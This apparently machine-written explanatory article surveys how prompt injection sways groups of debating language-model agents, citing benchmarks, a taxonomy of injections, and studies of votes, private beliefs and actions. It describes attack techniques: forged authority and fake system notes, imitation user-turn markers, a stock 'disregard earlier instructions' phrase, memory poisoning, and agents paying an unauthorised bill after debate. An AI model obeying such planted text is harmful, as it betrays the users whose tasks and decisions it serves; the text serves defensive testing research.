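# Measuring how far prompt injection changes the votes, beliefs and actions of language-model agents that decide in groups

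## Background: prompt injection and decisions by groups of agents

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. A third party plants text in material the software will read, such as a web page, an email or a report, worded to make the model do or conclude something its user did not ask for. The attack has grown more serious as language models have gained the ability to send messages, change files and make payments. In a less studied form of the attack, several models discuss a question and vote on it, and text that only one of them has read may sway the others through the discussion.

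### Agents, tools and planted text

A language model takes in a sequence of text and continues it. This text is called the context, and it can include the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, earlier messages and documents. An agent is a program that runs such a model in a loop and lets it act. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026), a review of 141 studies, gives the common definition of an agent as an autonomous system that uses a model's reasoning, planning, memory and tool use to perceive its surroundings and act toward a goal. Tools are ordinary functions, such as one that searches an inbox or one that sends a payment. To use a tool, the model writes the function's name and arguments (a tool call). The surrounding program runs the function and adds whatever it returns (the tool result) to the context as more text, and the model continues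 from there.

That last step is the weak point, because the model receives the whole context as one piece of text, even if the developer has carefully tracked which parts came from the user and which from a stranger's web page. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) describes the input as a flat stream of tokens (the word fragments in which models read text), from which the model must infer which parts carry authority. In an example from *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025), an employer asks a model to summarise a job candidate's strengths and weaknesses, and the candidate's CV contains a sentence telling the model to declare this candidate the best fit. To the model, the candidate's instruction looks much like the employer's, although it is part of the data.

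Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, described this route as indirect prompt injection, since the attacker never addresses the model and only leaves text where the model is likely to fetch it. They demonstrated it on working products, among them Bing's chat assistant. (In the direct form the attacker is the person typing. Only the indirect form matters here.)

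### The attack success rate

Two benchmarks from 2024 established how researchers measure the attack on a single agent. Both report an attack success rate, usually shortened to ASR:

ASR = attacked runs in which the attacker reaches the goal ÷ all attacked runs

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) pairs each of 17 user requests that require a tool to fetch outside content with each of 62 attacker instructions, giving 1,054 test cases. In one case, a user asks for reviews of a dentist, and one of the reviews is an instruction to book an appointment. Each test starts after the agent has fetched the planted text and measures only what the agent does next. An attack succeeds if the agent calls the attacker's tool or, when the goal is to steal data, if the agent both retrieves the data and sends it to the attacker. GPT-4, prompted to alternate written reasoning with tool calls, carried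 out 24% of the attacks, and 47% when the attacker's instruction followed a stock phrase telling the agent to disregard its earlier instructions.

Agents often produced garbled output that was neither a success nor a failure, so Zhan and colleagues computed the attack success rate once over all outputs and once over only the valid ones. They also found that about 30% of their draft attacker instructions left out a detail that the tool required. They filled these gaps by hand, because an agent that stops to ask for a missing detail, such as which currency to use, has not resisted the attack. When they read through the failed attacks, they found two kinds, both of which count as zero in the success rate. In some, the agent passed the planted order along to the user as if it were ordinary content, and in others it recognised the order as suspicious and refused.

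*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents in simulated working environments: an office workspace, a Slack account, a travel agency and a bank. It pairs 97 user tasks with a smaller set of attacker goals to produce 629 security cases. The agent plans and chooses its own tool calls, so it encounters the planted text only if it opens the email or page that contains it. Afterwards, a short piece of code inspects the environment to check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it completed the attacker's. The benchmark doesn't use a language model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too. Besides the attack success rate (ASR), *AgentDojo* reports the share of user tasks that the agent solves with no attack present, and the share of attacked cases in which it solves the user's task without harmful side effects.

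The models in both studies are now several generations old and their percentages are out of date, but the designs have remained more useful. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) still builds on AgentDojo, and also counts the successful attacks that leave no visible trace in the agent's final answer to its user.

### How a group of agents reaches a decision

In a deliberation, several agents answer a question and read one another's messages over one or more rounds. A program or a further agent then combines their answers into a decision. Most researchers call this multi-agent debate. The usual procedure is based on *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) and runs as follows.

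1. Each agent receives the question and answers it alone, with reasons.
2. The program copies every agent's answer into the contexts of the others and asks each agent for an updated answer.
3. Each agent writes a revised answer with the others' arguments in view.
4. The exchange and revision repeat for a fixed number of rounds.
5. The program counts the final answers and returns the most frequent one.

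The agents of Du and colleagues mostly converged on one answer by themselves. Later versions, such as the one in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), normally end with a majority vote. The second step, in which agents read each other's messages, is the most relevant to prompt injection because those messages enter the context as text, just as tool results do. Du and colleagues also noted that their agents were rather "agreeable" toward one another.

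Results differ on whether discussion makes groups of agents more accurate. In a test by Du and colleagues, three agents debating over two rounds got 82% of arithmetic problems right, against 67% for one agent and 69% for a vote without discussion. But in *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025), which tested five agents on seven benchmarks, voting without debate did better for one small open model. Its average accuracy was 77% with a vote alone, 74% with the best form of debate and 72% with a single agent.

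Choi and colleagues explain this with an idealised model that is also useful for thinking about influence. Each agent holds a weight for every possible answer, and its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's weight for every agent it saw give that answer. To use invented numbers, suppose an agent has a weight of 3 on "approve" and 1 on "reject", so its belief in "approve" is 0.75. It then sees five answers, including its own. If four are "approve", its belief in "approve" becomes (3 + 4) ÷ (4 + 5), or about 0.78. If someone has changed one of those four to "reject", it becomes (3 + 3) ÷ (4 + 5), or about 0.67. Choi and colleagues prove that under this rule the expected belief in the correct answer stays the same from round to round, so discussion by itself neither helps nor harms on average. The model includes how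 many agents give each answer but not how persuasive their messages are. That is a large omission here, because an agent influenced by planted text may argue differently as well as vote differently.

Designs vary a good deal around this pattern. Of the 151 that Motger and colleagues catalogued, 72.2% let every agent read every other and 86.1% pass messages on word for word, which would also carry along any injected wording that an agent repeats. In 38.4% a judge makes the final decision. In a chain, each agent reads only what its predecessor wrote, so an error near the start can travel all the way down. (A chain that merely hands over results, with no discussion, falls outside their definition of debate.)

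In another arrangement, a single representative consults its peers and then decides alone. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) reports that such a representative became less accurate as misleading peers became more common, were more capable, or argued at greater length. Other groups use a mediator, a model that drafts one consensus statement from what all the participants wrote. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes a case with five participants on whether Scotland should leave the United Kingdom, in which one participant's contribution is an order to the mediator to argue for leaving. An attacker in this design only has to sway the mediator and does not have to win a vote.

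### The supplier example

The following example and its figures are invented to illustrate the measurements. A company asks five agents whether to approve or reject a new supplier. Each agent receives the same short brief on the supplier's prices and delivery record. In round 1, each agent votes by itself and gives its reasons. In rounds 2 and 3, each agent reads the other four agents' latest messages and votes again. The majority in round 3 decides, so three votes are enough.

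Only Agent 1 has a tool for opening an inspection report on the supplier and another for filing a formal objection with the purchasing department. It can choose whether to open the report before its first vote. Someone with an interest in the outcome, perhaps a rival firm, has slipped a request into the report for its reader to vote "reject" and file an objection. The company wanted an honest vote and never asked for an objection.

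The passage is delivered when it enters agent 1's context, which makes agent 1 the exposed agent. (Some papers use "exposed" for the delivery itself.) Agents 2 to 5 are its peers, and the passage can reach them only through agent 1's messages. If agent 1 tries to file the objection, that is an attempt, whether or not the tool call works. It becomes a completed action when the objection appears in the purchasing department's records.

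### Why one rate is not enough for a group

Suppose an evaluator counts the attack as a success only when the objection is on file and the group has rejected the supplier. A run could then score zero for several reasons. Agent 1 may never have opened the report, or it may have read the passage and ignored it. It may have changed its vote but botched the tool call, or followed every instruction in the passage and been outvoted four to one. These cases call for different remedies, but the ASR does not distinguish them. A score of one does not establish that the attack changed the vote either, since agents in groups also change their votes when nobody attacks them.

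Published results show each of these gaps. The easiest to overlook is delivery, meaning whether the agent ever reads the planted text. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) placed the text in the result of an agent's first, second, third, fourth or fifth tool call, with 20 trials for each position. The attack succeeded in 12 trials at the first call, 4 at the second, 2 at the third and none at the fourth or fifth. The study describes only the first three positions as within the agent's sequence of calls, which suggests that the agent had often finished before making a fourth or fifth call. If so, the zeros at those positions are not evidence that the agent resisted the attack.

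An agent's opinion can change without a tool call, and the ASR does not count such a change. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026), one agent read ten planted comments about a political recall and then took a position, scored below zero if it opposed the recall and above zero if it supported it. Averaged over three models, comments in favour moved the score from −0.18 to −0.01. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the agent reading the comments, its score went from −0.11 to +0.16, so it switched from opposing the recall to supporting it. Comments against the recall had a weaker effect, about −0.07 on average.

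Failure to carry out an injected instruction is also ambiguous, since a model that uses tools badly can look safer than it is. The injected instruction in one AgentDojo attack was to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and send an email containing the user's personal details. The attack had a 0% success rate against GPT-4o, but Debenedetti and colleagues found that the model often did one of the two.

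A group's decision can be either better or worse than its members' individual votes. *MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for attacks on debating agents, scores wrong answers separately from unauthorised reads and writes. Its success rate for wrong answers covers only tasks that the group got right without an attack, so it is not directly comparable with AgentDojo's. In one case, three of five agents drew on databases containing fabricated documents and named the wrong person both before and after the debate. An orchestrator, a separate model that reads the final answers and decides, weighed the evidence and named the right person, whereas a majority vote over the same answers would have chosen the wrong one.

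The other case had the opposite result. The user had asked only for a change of address, but an injection in a shared file pointed the agents to a bill they had no permission to read. A single agent given the same file read the bill but did not pay it. Two of the five agents in the group recommended payment in their first answers, all five did after one round of debate, and the orchestrator sent the money. A test of the single agent alone would therefore have recorded no payment. This single case was picked to illustrate the danger and does not show how often it occurs.

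## Choosing the injected text and the place where it enters

Before the first run, a tester has to decide what text to inject, where it will enter the group, and whether its wording stays fixed or changes in response to the agents. A tester who injects only orders would not learn whether the group believes injected lies, which it may do even if it never obeys an injected order.

### Kinds of influence

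Planted text can influence an agent in at least four ways. An explicit instruction is an order, such as to vote "reject". A false claim supplies an invented fact, for example that the supplier failed a fire inspection, without an order. Forged authority means falsely attributing the order or claim to someone the agent has reason to heed, such as the purchasing department or a well-known expert. Slanted opinion consists of views that people may sincerely hold, selected or repeated so that one side dominates.

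Some researchers count only instructions as prompt injection. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for example, defines it as a string that instructs the agent to carry out a task different from its user's. By that definition the invented fire inspection is misinformation, and forged authority counts only if an order comes with it. The wider definition given earlier also covers text meant to change what an agent concludes, so it includes the invented inspection. It suits deliberations better, because an attacker who wants a particular vote need not give an order. Slanted opinion is the hardest case, because whether it counts depends on intent. Under the wide definition, the one-sided comments on a political recall, described above, count if someone planted them to move the agent, but not if a citizen posted them because she believed them.

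Results for one kind of injected text don't carry over to another because the right response differs. An agent should ignore an order that it finds in an inspection report, but it should consider the inspection results, since its user asked it to weigh the evidence. It may have no way to check whether those results are real. A model that has learned to disregard embedded orders may therefore still accept false claims, and a filter that looks for commands will miss such claims if they are well written.

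Even an explicit order is not always an injection. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, give the example of a document that contains a request to send the completed report to a certain address. The request is a legitimate command if the user told the agent to carry out the document's instructions, but just part of the content if the user wanted a summary. A tester therefore has to record the user's task and the sources the system trusts along with the planted text.

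### Nine properties to write down

Chang and colleagues classify injections by nine properties, each with two categories. They included a property only if no other property covered it and changing it affects which defences can work.

| Property | Question for the tester | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Source label | Does the system's policy trust the source of the text? | Untrusted or trusted |
| Fragmentation | Does one planted text contain the whole attack? | Single-payload or multi-payload |
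| Presentation visibility | Does the user's normal view show the text? | Visible or hidden |
| Instruction interpretability | Can a reviewer understand it without decoding or translating it? | Directly interpretable or transformation required |
| Conditionality | Does it apply only if a stated condition holds? | Unconditional or conditional |
| Agent state modification | Is it meant to change memory or settings that the agent keeps for later tasks? | Non agent modifying or agent modifying |
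| Topic relation | Does it concern the subject of the user's task? | Off-topic or on-topic |
| Intended effect | Is it meant to change which actions the agent takes, or only their content? | Tool-selection or content-only manipulation |
| Original-task completion | Does the attacker want the user's task to fail or come out wrong? | Task disrupting or task preserving |

The last two labels and the one for agent state describe the attacker's intent. An attack designed to leave the user's task intact keeps its "task preserving" label even if a weak agent fails at that task. The tester reports that outcome separately.

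Nine binary properties give 2⁹ = 512 combinations, which is too many to test. Chang and colleagues instead looked at two properties at a time, which gives 36 pairs with four combinations each, or 144 in total. Nine existing benchmarks together leave 19 of these 144 untested. Most attacks in the benchmarks are visible, self-contained, readable and unconditional, and have no lasting effect on the agent.

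A small experiment by Chang and colleagues shows why the gaps matter. They took 40 cases from the office workspace in AgentDojo, and GPT-5.6-Luna resisted all of them without any added defence. They then had another model rewrite each case so that the attack was conditional, on-topic and changed only content. The rewritten attacks succeeded in 7 of the 40 cases (17.5%). The experiment can't show which change made the difference, because all three properties changed at once and the rewriting model could also edit the user's task. But it does show that a model that resists every attack in a standard set can still be vulnerable to others. This is particularly relevant to deliberation, since a text that only pushes for a certain vote is also on-topic and changes only content.

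MELON, one of the defences tested, looks for injections by comparing what the agent does with and without the user's task. With MELON, 8 of the 40 rewritten attacks got through, compared with 7 without any defence. An injection that takes effect only under a certain condition can stay inactive during this comparison because the condition is not met.

The taxonomy does not cover how an injection spreads from agent to agent, which Chang and colleagues name as a possible addition. For a group, a tester also has to record where the text enters and which agents can read it there.

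### Tool results and shared memory

Tests of single agents usually plant the text in a tool result, and the format of that result can change the outcome. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two indexes of internet-connected servers for known injection phrases, and confirmed 15,387 planted instructions. About 70% were in parts of the page that a browser does not display, such as comments and headers. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, they measured how often a model followed these instructions while summarising a page. Compliance reached 8% among smaller models when the page came as plain text, but only 0.2% to 1.1% when it kept its structure. A tester who converts a document to plain text may therefore measure a higher rate than the real system would have.

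However, the instructions they found are poor material for testing a vote. The most common was an order to return random numbers. In the main web crawl, site operators had planted about 81% of the instructions on their own sites, often to detect or deter automated visitors. A search for known phrases also misses false claims that contain no order, so these figures don't show how common false claims are.

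Injected text can cause a longer-lasting problem when it enters shared memory. If agents keep notes in a common store, an instruction saved there can reach every agent that reads the store, even if nobody repeats it in the discussion. Chang and colleagues describe an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that began with an ordinary-looking document about Albert Einstein. The assistant wrote the summary its user wanted and asked whether it had been helpful. Either answer made the assistant save a malicious instruction, which then influenced later conversations. The system may trust a stored instruction even though it came from an untrusted document. Testers who use this entry point have to wipe the memory between runs, or an attacked run may contaminate the next clean one.

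### A participant's submission

An attacker can also take part in the group and submit the injected text as an opinion. *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy* (Gudiño, Contet and colleagues, 2025) tests this on language models that draft a consensus statement from citizens' opinions. The opinions came from a 2023 experiment in the United Kingdom, in which groups of about five people wrote about policies such as the minimum wage and universal basic income. For 62 questions, the researchers replaced one person's opinion with an injected text. A model drafted one statement from the original opinions and another from the altered set. A classifier labelled each statement as agreeing with the policy, disagreeing with it or ambiguous, and any change of label counted as a successful attack. The researchers kept only cases in which the original statement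 matched the majority of the human participants, which left 35,521 pairs of statements.

One study compared five rhetorical strategies: direct orders, claims that agreement is impossible, emotional appeals, invented expert endorsements and invented statistics. On three small models, orders and claims of impossibility changed 35% to 52% of the statements, while emotional appeals and invented statistics changed 25% to 32%. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* extends the study to seven models and again finds orders and claims of impossibility the most effective.

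In the extended study, the effect also depended on the group's initial position. Texts supporting the policy turned 79.2% of ambiguous statements into agreement, compared with 58% of statements that had originally disagreed. Texts criticising it turned 49.2% of ambiguous statements and 35.3% of agreeing ones into disagreement. A tester who picks only closely divided questions will therefore get a higher rate than one who picks clear-cut ones, and the rate also depends on whether the injected text supports or criticises the policy. Larger groups were not fully protected. In a further test on statements by Swiss parliamentary candidates, one injected text still changed some outcomes among more than 30 contributors.

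The injected text replaced a genuine opinion, so some of the measured effect may come from losing that opinion rather than from the text itself. If a group is split three to two and the attacker overwrites one of the three, the remaining opinions are tied, and an ambiguous statement would be a fair summary. Adding the text as an extra submission would avoid this problem. The five strategies also overlap, since some of the emotional appeals include a demand that the consensus statement adopt the attacker's position. The models were all small or lightweight, so the percentages are weak evidence of how stronger models would behave.

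### Text from a tool and text from a user

The remaining entry point is a peer's message. The tester has to find out how the debate program delivers these messages, because it might pass them on like tool results or paste them into the user's turn. Dave Fisher, who runs a one-person alignment research company, compared tool text and user text in a post on the online forum LessWrong, reporting a little over 5,000 trials on 42 models. In the basic test, a user asks about the weather in Boston, and the tool result gives the weather followed by an instruction to reply with a nonsense code.

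Claude Opus 5 disobeyed the order in all six runs that placed it in the tool result and obeyed in all six that placed the same words in the user's turn. Fisher then left the order in the tool result but surrounded it with imitation markers that made it look like the start of a new user turn. The model obeyed in a third of runs with one generic marker style and in 83% with markers copied from another company's format. Compliance went back to zero when the markers were removed and the wording was left unchanged. If a debate program pastes peers' answers into the user's turn, the other agents could therefore be more likely to obey an order when agent 1 repeats it than when they read it in the original document.

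Fisher also varied what the order demanded. In results pooled over many models, a calm order to include the code somewhere in the answer worked in 85 of 96 runs. A calm order to give only the code, and so to drop the user's question, worked in 33 of 96, and a forceful version worked in 37 of 96. The demand made far more difference than the tone, although including a code is also easier to score as a success.

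In another test, a customer's support ticket contained an order to refund $500, and the models issued 34 refunds in 144 runs. A calm text labelled as a system note worked in 24 of 48 runs, a blunt order to override the refund policy in 9 of 48, and a polite aside in 1 of 48. The blunt order did worse than the system note here, whereas direct orders did best against the small consensus-writing models of Gudiño and colleagues. The best strategy evidently depends on the model and the task, so a tester cannot rely on a ranking from another study.

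Fisher ran the trials in three days, with six runs per model for each condition. He reports four scoring or design errors, each of which affected a main figure, and he corrected them by rescoring his saved outputs. The post also contains inconsistencies. For instance, it gives the size of 16 large models as 31 to 675 billion parameters, but the refund results for this group include a model with 20 billion. His data are in a public repository, so others can check them. The large contrasts, such as none of six against all six, are unlikely to be chance, but rankings of individual models and small differences between conditions need replication before anyone builds on them.

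In 62 of 86 trials described in the post, qwen3.5 identified the order as an injection in its written reasoning, yet it obeyed in 39. Fisher thinks the model guessed that the grader wanted compliance. A nonsense code makes it obvious that the run is a test, so he recommends planting text with a believable purpose.

### Fixed and adaptive text

He and colleagues call an attack static when the tester writes the texts in advance and does not change them. In an iterative-adaptive attack, the attacker sees what the agent did, revises the text and tries again, often hundreds of times. He and colleagues use a separate term, defence-adaptive, for attacks in which the attacker knows how the defence works, because researchers have used "adaptive" for both kinds of attack.

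A fixed set gives only a lower bound on susceptibility. For a given deliberation, let p(d) be the probability that text d achieves the attacker's goal. A capable attacker looks for the text with the highest p(d) among all possible texts, whereas the tester has tried only those in a fixed set F. Hence:

average p(d) in F ≤ highest p(d) in F ≤ highest p(d) among all texts

Suppose three injected texts succeed 2%, 5% and 30% of the time. Their average is about 12%, but an attacker who had tested all three would use the third, and a fourth that nobody has written yet might work better still. The highest true success rate among the tested texts is therefore a lower bound on what an attacker who searches well could achieve, though an estimate of that rate from a few runs can be too high by chance. Most planted text on the web is much cruder, so a fixed set of good attacks may well overstate the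 risk an agent faces day to day.

Results from He and colleagues, who also trained agents to resist injections, suggest how large the gap between ready-made and adaptive attacks can be. According to *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, a Help Net Security news report on the study, ready-made attacks succeeded against two of the trained models less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers that rewrote their texts over around 250 tries per task succeeded on up to 10% of tasks. But the researchers had picked those 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them against an untrained model, so the comparison may exaggerate the benefit of adapting. *PISmith* (2026), which describes a method for training an attacking model, likewise argues that an attacker that adapts to a specific defence finds weaknesses that a fixed library of templates would miss.

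Adapting the text against a full group of five agents over three rounds takes at least 15 model calls per try, so 250 tries take at least 3,750 calls for a single question, not counting the attacking model's own. The tester can use fewer calls by adapting the text against the exposed agent alone and then running the result in the full group. This still gives a lower bound, since the text that best sways the exposed agent need not be the one that makes it most persuasive to its peers. With either method, the tester should measure the final text in fresh runs, because the search will have favoured texts that scored well by chance.

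A fixed text is plausible in the supplier example, because a rival firm that slips a passage into a report gets no feedback from the company's agents. The rival could, however, test the passage beforehand on its own copy of the same model.

### Counting techniques instead of texts

The size of a fixed set of injected texts can be a misleading guide to its usefulness. He et al. ran two automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 pairs of user tasks and attacker goals. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the pairs and collected 7,132 successful texts, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. They then trained one copy of the model to resist each collection and tested both copies on 40 tasks with three attacks that neither had seen. Under the most successful of these attacks, the copy trained on the larger collection failed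 on 47.5% of the tasks and the other copy on 27.5%.

The larger collection also produced the weaker defence in two of the three other set-ups, which used a second model, a second training method or both. The difference in all three was only one or two tasks out of 40, so most of the evidence for the pattern comes from the first comparison, with 19 failures against 11.

He and colleagues suspect that both attackers kept rewording a few tricks, such as a false statement that the user's task is already finished. To test this, they needed a measure that ignores wording. They had a language model describe how each successful text redirects the agent, leaving out details such as account numbers, and converted each description into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then computed a limited set of basic techniques, d₁, d₂ and so on, from which a weighted sum approximately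 reproduces each description x:

x ≈ w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …, with most of the weights equal to zero

Two texts can use the same techniques while sharing almost no words. A grading model scored, from 0 to 1, how fully the techniques in a collection explained attacks from another source. The score should rise as long as an attacker keeps finding relevant new techniques. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stayed flat or fell after the first two of nine intervals. When the researchers rewarded an attacker for techniques it had not used before, the score reached about 0.60. Help Net Security notes that the researchers have not checked the grading model against human judgement and do not claim that narrow coverage is the only reason for the weaker defence.

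Twenty rewordings of one trick are closer to 20 repeats of one test case than to 20 separate cases. Pooling results for different tricks makes the attack success rate depend on how many rewordings of each trick the set contains. Suppose 900 texts use a trick that works 1% of the time and 100 use one that works 40% of the time. The pooled rate is (9 + 40) ÷ 1,000, or 4.9%, which describes neither trick. It is better to report how many tricks the set covers and the success rate for each.

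Other collections are similarly concentrated. Just 54 templates account for 95% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web. LLMail-Inject, a dataset from a public competition, contains 208,095 different attack texts, but Chang and colleagues point out that the competition had only four attack scenarios.

### The text for the supplier example

For the supplier example, the tester chooses explicit instructions, which count as prompt injection under both definitions. As before, each passage contains an order to vote "reject" and file an objection, and it enters through the inspection report, which is an untrusted source because it comes from outside the company. The passage is single-payload, visible, directly interpretable and unconditional. It is on-topic because it concerns the supplier, and it is not meant to change the agent's memory. The attack is tool-selection manipulation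 because nobody asked the agent to file an objection, and it is task disrupting because the dictated vote replaces the honest one the company wanted.

The tester writes 20 passages, five wordings for each of four techniques: a plain order, an order that claims to come from the purchasing department, a false notice that the review is finished apart from these two steps, and an order laid out like an entry in a task list. Every passage includes a canary, a unique string that would show how far the text has spread if it reappeared in a peer's message. The canary looks like an ordinary inspection reference number so that it doesn't give away the test. The passages stay fixed, so the results will be a lower bound. They will apply only to pushes toward "reject".

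In a separate set of runs, the tester replaces the order with a false claim that the supplier failed a fire inspection. The tester does not pool these results with those from the 20 passages.

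## Recording votes, beliefs and actions

A run of the supplier example produces fifteen votes, a transcript and perhaps an objection in the purchasing department's records. The tester has to decide in advance what to score, because an injected passage can change an agent's vote, belief or actions without changing the others. A vote is the option an agent chooses in front of the group. Belief here means how strongly the agent favours an option, measured separately from its public vote. An action is a tool call that does what the attacker wanted.

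### Votes

The simplest score is whether the agent votes for the attacker's option in the last round. Two other scores compare that final vote with the agent's first vote. A change of vote is any difference between the two, while a change to the attacker's option means the agent first voted for something else and finally voted for the attacker's option. The denominator for this last score should include only agents that did not first vote for the attacker's option, because the others cannot make this change.

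Suppose an attacker wants five agents to vote "reject". At first, four vote "approve" and one votes "reject". By round 3, one of the four has switched to "reject" and the original dissenter has switched to "approve". The rate of change to the attacker's option is one in four, because only four agents could switch to it. The share voting "reject" is still one in five, so a tester who kept only the final tally would miss both changes.

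Agents also often change their votes without an attack. *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026), which simulates a jury, reports an average of two vote changes per run when Llama-4-Scout played the jurors. Adding one line that told jurors to weigh all the evidence and not cling to first instincts raised the average to six. GPT-4o averaged one change with or without the line. Each average comes from only three runs, but a threefold rise from one harmless sentence is a good reason not to use the raw number of vote changes as a measure of an attack's effect.

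*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) separates some of the causes of vote changes. Each agent first answers in isolation, then revises its answer after seeing its own earlier answer alone, with the other agents' answers, or with their answers and reasoning. The first condition shows how often an agent changes its vote just because it is asked again.

In the supplier example, agent 1 opens the report before its first vote. If the passage works at once, agent 1 votes "reject" in all three rounds, so its vote never changes. To detect the effect, the tester needs to either compare these votes with those from runs without the passage or measure agent 1's opinion before it opens the report.

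### Opinions on a scale

A tester can ask for a stance, such as a number from −1 (firmly against the supplier) to +1 (firmly in favour), or for a probability that approving the supplier is the right decision. Both can show a shift too small to change a vote. Models differ in their starting points. *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, the study of comments on a political recall described earlier, found an average stance of −0.36 for GPT-4.1 and −0.06 for Gemini 2.5 Flash before either saw any planted comments. It therefore scored each stance against a matching run on the same case without the comments.

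Probabilities near 0 or 1 are easier to compare as log-odds:

log-odds of "approve" = ln(probability of "approve" ÷ probability of "reject")

The log-odds of approval are zero when the agent is undecided, positive when it favours approval and negative when it favours rejection. If the probability of approval falls from 0.90 to 0.60, the vote is still "approve", but the log-odds drop from 2.20 to 0.41.

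With some models, the tester can also read the probability assigned to each possible next token. If a model gives "approve" a probability of 0.6 and "reject" 0.3 just before it votes, the log-odds are ln(0.6 ÷ 0.3), or 0.69. This method needs no extra question, but many commercial services do not provide the probabilities. It also works less well for models that reason in writing before they vote, because the written reasoning has usually determined the vote by then and the probabilities will be close to 0 or 1.

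The measured change in belief also depends on when agents are asked. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion Propagation*, asked agents for their position on a controversial claim before a persuasive message, right after it, and after eight unrelated questions and answers. They called a change "persisted" if it survived the unrelated questions and "faded" if the agent returned to its first position. With an appeal to authority, GPT-4.1-nano made a change that persisted in 69% of trials and one that faded in 21%. But in the baseline condition, which used no persuasion tactic, it made a change that persisted in 52%. For Llama-3.1-8B the baseline figure was 87%, higher than for any of the five tactics. The tactics therefore did not cause most of the apparent persuasion of these small models.

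### Private answers

An agent that states its stance or probability in the discussion may tailor it to the group. A tester can instead ask privately by copying the agent's context just before it votes, putting the question to the copy in a separate model call, and discarding the copy afterwards. Neither the other agents nor the original agent sees this exchange, so it cannot influence the discussion or make the agent stick to its private answer later.

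*Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of this method among agents under attack. Ten agents discussed a factual question for 16 rounds, with zero, one or three of them repeatedly arguing for the same false answer. After every round, each honest agent answered the question privately. A language model labelled each private answer as true, false, mixed or uncertain, and separately labelled each public message as endorsing, rejecting, hedging on or ignoring the false claim.

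Without an attacker, 0.6% of the honest agents ended with the false answer in private. One attacker raised this to 44.8% and three raised it to 60.5%, averaged over six models and three sets of questions. The attack looked much less effective in the public transcripts. With three attackers, the honest agents privately held the false answer in 51.6% of the turns in which they had already heard it, but publicly endorsed it in 19.7%. When an agent held the false answer, it ignored that answer in 37% of its public messages and hedged in 21%. Agents that still held the true answer publicly rejected the false one in only 62% of their turns.

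These attackers were full members of the group who repeated their claim round after round, so the figures do not predict the effect of one passage in a report. The labels also depend on the model that assigned them. A second model from a different company agreed with the labels on 87.5% of 200 private answers, and correcting for its disagreements would lower the 60.5% figure to 57.8%. The supplier example mostly avoids this problem because the private answer can be limited to "approve", "reject" and a probability.

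Other studies found the opposite gap, in which agents went along in public but disagreed in private. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) put 20 agents in a discussion and gave 16 of them private views that opposed a group norm. Across eight models, agents conformed publicly at rates of 64% to 94%. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026) describes a debate in which an agent endorsed a bill in public and opposed it off the record. The agent also rated the statement that opposing the endorsement could strain relations within its coalition, giving it −2 in public and +1 off the record.

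Huang and colleagues relate the difference to research on people, which finds that majorities tend to change what others say, while persistent minorities tend to change what others think. In their study, attackers were a minority, three of the ten agents. The tasks also differ, because an agent whose instructions give it an opinion can reread them to keep that opinion, whereas an agent answering a trivia question from memory has nothing to reread. A tester cannot assume either pattern, so both answers have to be collected.

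The wording of the private question matters because an agent asked what it concludes "from the discussion" may only report what the others claimed. Huang and colleagues checked for this by asking agents for their own view, and the false answers persisted. Timing can also create false contradictions between public and private answers. In their design, agents spoke one after another and answered privately only between rounds, so an agent could reject the claim, hear two more speakers, and then give the false answer in private. The supplier agents all vote on the same earlier messages, so asking the private question at the same point avoids this problem.

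*Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) halves the number of calls by having the agent write its private and public answers on separate lines of one reply. However, the agent can see its private answer when it writes the public one, and may try to make them match. *Phantom Consensus* (2026) adds a third question, which asks what the agent thinks the others privately believe. An agent may vote "reject" because it wrongly thinks its colleagues want to, and neither its vote nor its own private answer would reveal that mistake.

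### Reading a premise the agent never states

A private answer is also text the model writes in reply to a question. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) instead examined the model's internal activations, which are the numbers it computes while producing its next word. They wanted to find out whether an agent that gives in to a majority has dropped its earlier view or only stopped stating it.

They first tried to read an agent's preferred answer from its activations as it answered a multiple-choice question. To test the method, they had a coordinator tell agents which letter to report regardless of their own answer. If the method measured private preference, it should have ranked the agent's own letter first, but it did so in none of 1,000 cases. Given this result, the next-token log-odds described above, when taken at a public vote, probably measure what the agent is about to say rather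 than what it privately prefers.

Ni and Zou then turned to questions with an unstated middle step. In one example, the agent must name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. To answer "Madrid", it has to work out that the church is in Spain, which nobody in the conversation mentions. They call this middle step the bridge. Each agent first answered alone, and only those that answered correctly continued. Three scripted peers then gave the same wrong answer, such as "Rome", and a moderator asked the agent again.

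To look for the bridge, the researchers used the Jacobian lens, a method that translates activations in the middle of the network into a ranking of words the model is disposed to say. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer passes on a list of numbers, h. The lens computes a score for every token in the vocabulary:

scores = W · norm(J · h)

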